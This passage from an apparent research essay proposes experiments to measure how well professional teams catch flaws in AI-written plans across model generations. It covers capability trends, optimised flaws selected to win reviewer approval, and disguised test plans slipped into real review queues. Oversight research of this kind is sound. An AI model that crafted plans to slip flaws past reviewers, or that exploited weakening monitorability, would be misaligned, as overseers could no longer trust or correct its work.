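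A flat trend can be misleading too. While models are too weak to write a working backdoor, making them slightly stronger changes nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that capability does not matter. Results can change quickly once models pass that threshold. A plateau at high capability is more reassuring, because even a much more capable system gains nothing beyond it. But nobody knows whether plan review has such a plateau, or whether people could still catch anything if a planner reached it.

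Researchers also struggle to keep the task the same across generations. If a model gets 25% of answers wrong, 400 answers contain about 100 errors. If its successor gets 1% wrong, researchers need about 10,000 answers to collect as many. They can switch to harder questions, but then the detection rate may change because of the questions rather than the model. Planting flaws would supply enough errors, but the experiment would no longer measure how the model's own errors change.

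Reviewers also change between model generations. They may improve with practice, as the raters in the study by Jain and colleagues seem to have done, and this improvement could hide a similar increase in how hard the errors are to spot. Experience with one model can also mislead reviewers about the next. People who have learned that a model is bad at arithmetic may waste time checking sums that its successor always gets right.

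Reviewers who become more lenient as they come to trust the models would also catch fewer flaws, even if their skill stayed the same. Detection rates across model generations therefore mean little without the matching false alarm rates.

Other changes between generations would probably make extrapolations from older models too optimistic. Newer models contain more of the knowledge reviewers have, which leaves reviewers less to add, and developers may have trained these models more heavily on human approval. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

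### How quickly measurements go out of date

The time horizon is the most widely used measure of how fast AI agents are improving. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that an agent can be expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a study of human reviewers that took a year to design, run and publish would describe models with about a tenth of the time horizon of current models.

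A tenfold increase in time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond that, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. As a result, a plot of detection rates against time horizons could bend even if detection rates changed steadily with real improvements in the models.

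*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks may show which of two models is better without showing by how much. If so, researchers could use benchmarks to check whether detection rates fall as models improve, but not to predict how far they will fall at a given capability gap.

The doubling time of METR's time horizon trend is more certain than any individual model's time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a shift of that size equals about four months of progress.

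Measurements of a model's capability are particularly uncertain when the model can do nearly all the available tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. An interval that wide makes it very hard to place reviewers' results for that model on a trend line.

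Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to set up. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars. Researchers studying how people review long plans would face similar costs whenever they needed specialists to establish which plans were sound, and they would also have to pay the reviewers.

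It is also unclear how fast AI systems are improving at planning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. A drug programme is very hard to check, so the kidney panel cannot use METR's doubling time to predict how soon it will face a planner whose flaws it can no longer find.

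## What a more predictive study would look like

Dhanorkar and colleagues observe that controlled studies of oversight have mostly used artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. A better study would give professional teams days to review each plan, then carry out every plan to see whether the teams had judged it correctly. Measuring a trend across model generations reliably would also require comparable teams to review comparable plans from each model.

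### A task in which researchers can try every plan

The kidney programme is a poor subject for such a study, because nobody can run hundreds of drug programmes to see which ones fail. Moving a hospital's prescription records to a new computer system over a weekend would work better. The plan might fill 60 pages and cover the order of the transfer, the rules for converting doses and what to do if something breaks. A flawed plan might copy the records on Friday night and lose every dose change that doctors make on Saturday.

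Researchers could run each plan on a copy of the system with invented patients and count how many would receive the wrong dose. They could also run the rejected plans to see which flaws were serious. The copy would leave out some things, such as how tired nurses cope with an unfamiliar screen. Reviewers could test single steps on a small sample of records but not run the whole plan, because a real panel cannot see a plan's full results before deciding whether to approve it.

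### Three sources of flaws

In the main comparison, half of the plans would be sound. The rest would contain natural, planted or optimised flaws in equal numbers.

To collect plans with natural flaws, researchers would have a model write one draft plan for each task and keep the drafts that failed. If only 1% failed, 1,600 drafts would yield about 16 flawed plans, and computers could run all the drafts.

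To produce optimised flaws, the same model would write 64 drafts for each task. A second model, trained on other professionals' verdicts, would pick the draft reviewers were most likely to approve, and researchers would again keep the failures. This method works even with models that outsiders cannot retrain. Varying the number of drafts would show whether flaws become harder to catch as selection gets stronger, although training against reviewers might have larger effects than selection.

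Professionals would plant flaws in sound plans, which takes practice. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 error types. The first attempt failed. Good errors often involved deleting something, such as a statistical transformation that a meta-analysis needed, rather than inserting a mistake. *Tampered ML* (2026) offers a useful check in which reviewers see an original and an altered experiment design side by side and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

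The sound plans should include both single drafts and drafts picked from 64, so that a polished style does not give away a flaw.

### Teams, tools and model generations

Each team would have a database engineer, a pharmacist and a hospital operations manager, and would spend two working days on each of 12 plans. Researchers would randomly assign teams to six groups, two for each of three generations of planner. One group in each pair would have an AI critic from the same generation as the planner. The other could not use AI at all, which is unlike most offices but necessary for the comparison.

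Everything else would stay the same across the six groups, including the teams' makeup, time and pay, the length of the plans and the share of plans that are flawed. Nobody would learn the results until the end. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) illustrate why oversight needs to be measured separately. They choose a rule for when an AI agent's work should go to a person, freeze it, and test it on new cases. On a clinical audit, two systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time, but to meet the same reliability target, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

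Team members would record private verdicts before talking to one another, and each team would give a provisional verdict after two hours. Researchers could then estimate what discussion and extra time add, without hiring more teams. But people who commit to an early verdict may be reluctant to change it.

Teams could approve a plan, reject it or send it back, but would score a detection only if they named a real defect. Experts would judge the objections without knowing which group each team belonged to. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), the same three experts assessed all 280 outputs of an automated research system without knowing which version had produced them. Their average agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so blinded experts would probably still make some scoring errors.

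To measure the capability gap, twenty more teams would write their own plans. If the newest model's plans succeeded more often than the best teams' plans, the model would be a superhuman planner for this one task.

### What each view predicts

Supporters of each view should agree on its predictions before anyone sees the data. The table gives a reasonable version of them.

| Comparison | Laboratory rates understate the danger | Laboratory rates overstate it | Only matched experiments predict |
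|---|---|---|---|
| Newest planner against oldest, no critic | d′ falls | d′ may fall | d′ follows the measured capability gap, not the model's age |
| Newest planner against oldest, with critics of the same generation | d′ still falls | d′ stays level or rises | Results without critics are a poor guide |
| Optimised flaws against natural ones | Optimised flaws are harder to catch, increasingly so with more drafts | Critics and extra time remove most of the difference | Results for planted flaws predict neither |
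| Two days against two hours | Little gain on the newest planner's flaws | Large gain for every planner | Short reviews rank the groups wrongly |
| Newest planner's detection rate against a forecast from the older two | Lower than forecast | As forecast or higher, with critics | Far from the forecast, in either direction |

The last comparison tests prediction most directly. Researchers would publish forecasts for the newest planner while its results were sealed. With the team numbers proposed below, the measured detection rate for that planner would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in each group, so a forecast that differed from it by less than that could still be right. If forecasts based on older planners and short reviews were repeatedly that close, the case for insisting on matched experiments would be much weaker.

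*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how to rehearse such a study cheaply. It had an AI model check AI-written financial summaries, some of which contained one wrong figure. The hypotheses, design and analysis code were fixed after a 66-trial pilot and before the main run, but were not filed with an outside registry. A similar rehearsal could expose ambiguous tasks, but it would provide no direct evidence about people.

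### How many reviews are enough

Suppose researchers want to tell a detection rate of 39%, as in the programming study, from one of 55%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it is real. The number of reviews of flawed plans they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. This gives about 150.

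Reviews by the same team are correlated because some teams are better than others. If each team reviews m flawed plans and the correlation between its results is ρ, researchers must multiply the number of reviews needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six flawed plans per team and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, which raises the number from 150 to 225 reviews per group. That requires 38 teams per group, or 228 teams across all six groups.

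Most of the predictions concern d′, which is harder to measure because it also depends on the false alarm rate. If teams in both groups wrongly reject 20% of sound plans, a rise in detection from 39% to 55% raises d′ by about 0.4. To find that difference as reliably, researchers would need about 520 reviews of flawed plans and 520 of sound plans in each group. With 38 teams per group, they would have an 80% chance of finding a change of about 0.6. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment suggests a fall of about that size, but researchers could easily miss a smaller one.

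The number of different flaws matters too, because some are much harder to catch than others, as Dissanayake and colleagues found. Suppose detection rates for individual flaws have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If researchers compared six natural flaws with six optimised ones, the margin of error would be about 23 points, however many teams reviewed them. With 48 of each kind, or 16 from each planner, it would be about 8 points. Comparing teams with and without critics avoids this problem because both can review the same plans, but different planners write different plans. The chance of distinguishing a 39% detection rate for one planner from a 55% rate for another would therefore be closer to two in three.

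The study needs a group that rarely sees a flaw, because people miss more flaws when flaws are rare (the prevalence effect). This group would be the hardest part to run. If 5% of plans were flawed, a team would have to review 120 plans to see six flawed ones, which would take 240 working days. A smaller version would give 38 teams 20 plans each, with one flawed plan somewhere in the last ten. Researchers could then reliably detect a large drop in the share of flaws caught, such as from 55% to 31%, but not a modest one.

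### What a perfect record can establish

Suppose the teams caught every flaw in 300 reviews of flawed plans. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Researchers could therefore rule out a miss rate much above 1%, but only for plans like those the teams reviewed. If the 300 reviews covered only 30 different flaws, up to about 10% of similar flaws could still be ones that every team would miss.

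*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) describes 51 disguised test cases that a Houston laboratory gave its firearms examiners over five and a half years. The examiners never matched items from different guns or ruled out a true match, but they answered "inconclusive" in 74% of the comparisons between different guns and 31% of those from the same gun. That was often the right answer, because some of the evidence was deliberately poor. An error count alone would leave out these answers, so researchers should also report how often teams send plans back.

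### Test items in real review queues

People may behave differently when they know they are in a study. Parsons, Reilly and colleagues (2001), in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing*, sent the same blood samples to up to 42 laboratories twice, once as an announced test and once disguised as ordinary patients' samples. The laboratories returned unacceptable results for 4.5% of the announced samples and 17.7% of the disguised ones. If plan reviewers responded similarly, an experiment they knew about would greatly understate their usual miss rate.

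Knowing about a test can also make people more suspicious. In *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists would have recalled 18.5% to 34% of women for further tests, compared with about 10% at a first screening in Australian practice. They knew that no patient would be affected and may have expected more cancers than usual, but they also lacked the earlier images they normally use.

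An organisation could avoid this problem by slipping test plans into its ordinary review queue. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston laboratory does this in several departments. Between 2015 and 2018, its staff completed 901 test cases, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 of them as tests. Some had handwriting too neat for a police officer, so the organisers began writing with their other hand. One examiner recognised a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never handled it.

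Anyone who spots a test earns a gift card, while a wrong guess costs $1. People give reasons for their guesses, which the laboratory uses to disguise its tests better. Hundl and colleagues suggest that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff.

A disguised plan would be harder to make than a disguised blood sample, because reviewers might want to question the plan's author. Results would also accumulate slowly. The laboratory aims for test cases to equal 5% of each department's monthly work. At that rate, a panel that reviewed 100 plans a year would see five tests and take 60 years to reach 300. Sixty similar organisations could reach 300 in a year by pooling their results, but the pooled results would describe the average panel and not any particular one.

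Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results for each screener and drawing on a large library of representative threats. Such tests also make targets more common. If 2% of a panel's real plans are flawed and flawed test plans make up 5% of its queue, about 7% of the queue is flawed. The panel may therefore catch more of the real flaws than it would without the tests.

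An organisation could also give some teams a test plan openly and others the same plan disguised as a real one, as Parsons and colleagues did with blood samples. The difference between the two groups' results would indicate how far to adjust the results of open experiments.

### Ethics, cost and funding

Disguised tests deceive employees and take time from real work. Staff should know that tests occur, and managers should not punish individuals over a handful of results. If a reviewer approves a test plan, someone must stop it before anyone carries it out. Relaxing the usual rules on consent has some precedent. An ethics board approved the study reported in *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) and waived informed consent. In that study, nine radiologists reread mammograms they had already assessed in the clinic.

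Studying optimised flaws also carries a risk of misuse, because a model that predicts which bad plans reviewers will approve could help someone get bad plans approved. Researchers should restrict access to the model and to any detailed list of what reviewers miss.

The main comparison would take about 16,400 working days of professional time, and the group that rarely sees a flaw would add about 4,600. At an assumed £600 a day, reviewers alone would cost about £12.6 million. The study would need about 800 reviewers, compared with an average of 309 participants in the 22 experiments examined by Raees and Papangelis. Most of the extra cost therefore comes from using professionals for weeks at a time. A first stage could drop the middle generation and the group that rarely sees a flaw, cutting the cost to about £6.6 million.

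Several existing proposals cover parts of this design. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls for trials in which people check AI systems' work, including unfamiliar code and streams of work that are nearly all sound. It also wants small pilots of such studies to improve their design. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having non-experts and AI agents work together on research problems with known answers, while varying the teams' structure and review methods.

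Funding on the necessary scale is harder to find. AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes an international fund, launched in 2025, that awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The full study would cost almost half of that total. The fund is closed to applications, and AISI thought a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists cognitive science among the funded fields, but none of the three projects it describes tests human reviewers. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* includes a project more similar to this study, at Morgan State University, that compares people's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI tools.

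### Plans from a system that does not exist

Even the full study could sample plans only from existing models. If researchers choose at random from a planner's plans, they can generalise their findings to its other plans for similar tasks, but not to the plans of a planner that nobody has built.

Researchers could repeat the study with each new model, but to apply the results to the next one, they would still have to assume that its flaws were no harder to catch. If teams caught all 300 flaws in the newest model's plans, the 1% limit would not apply to its successor without that assumption.
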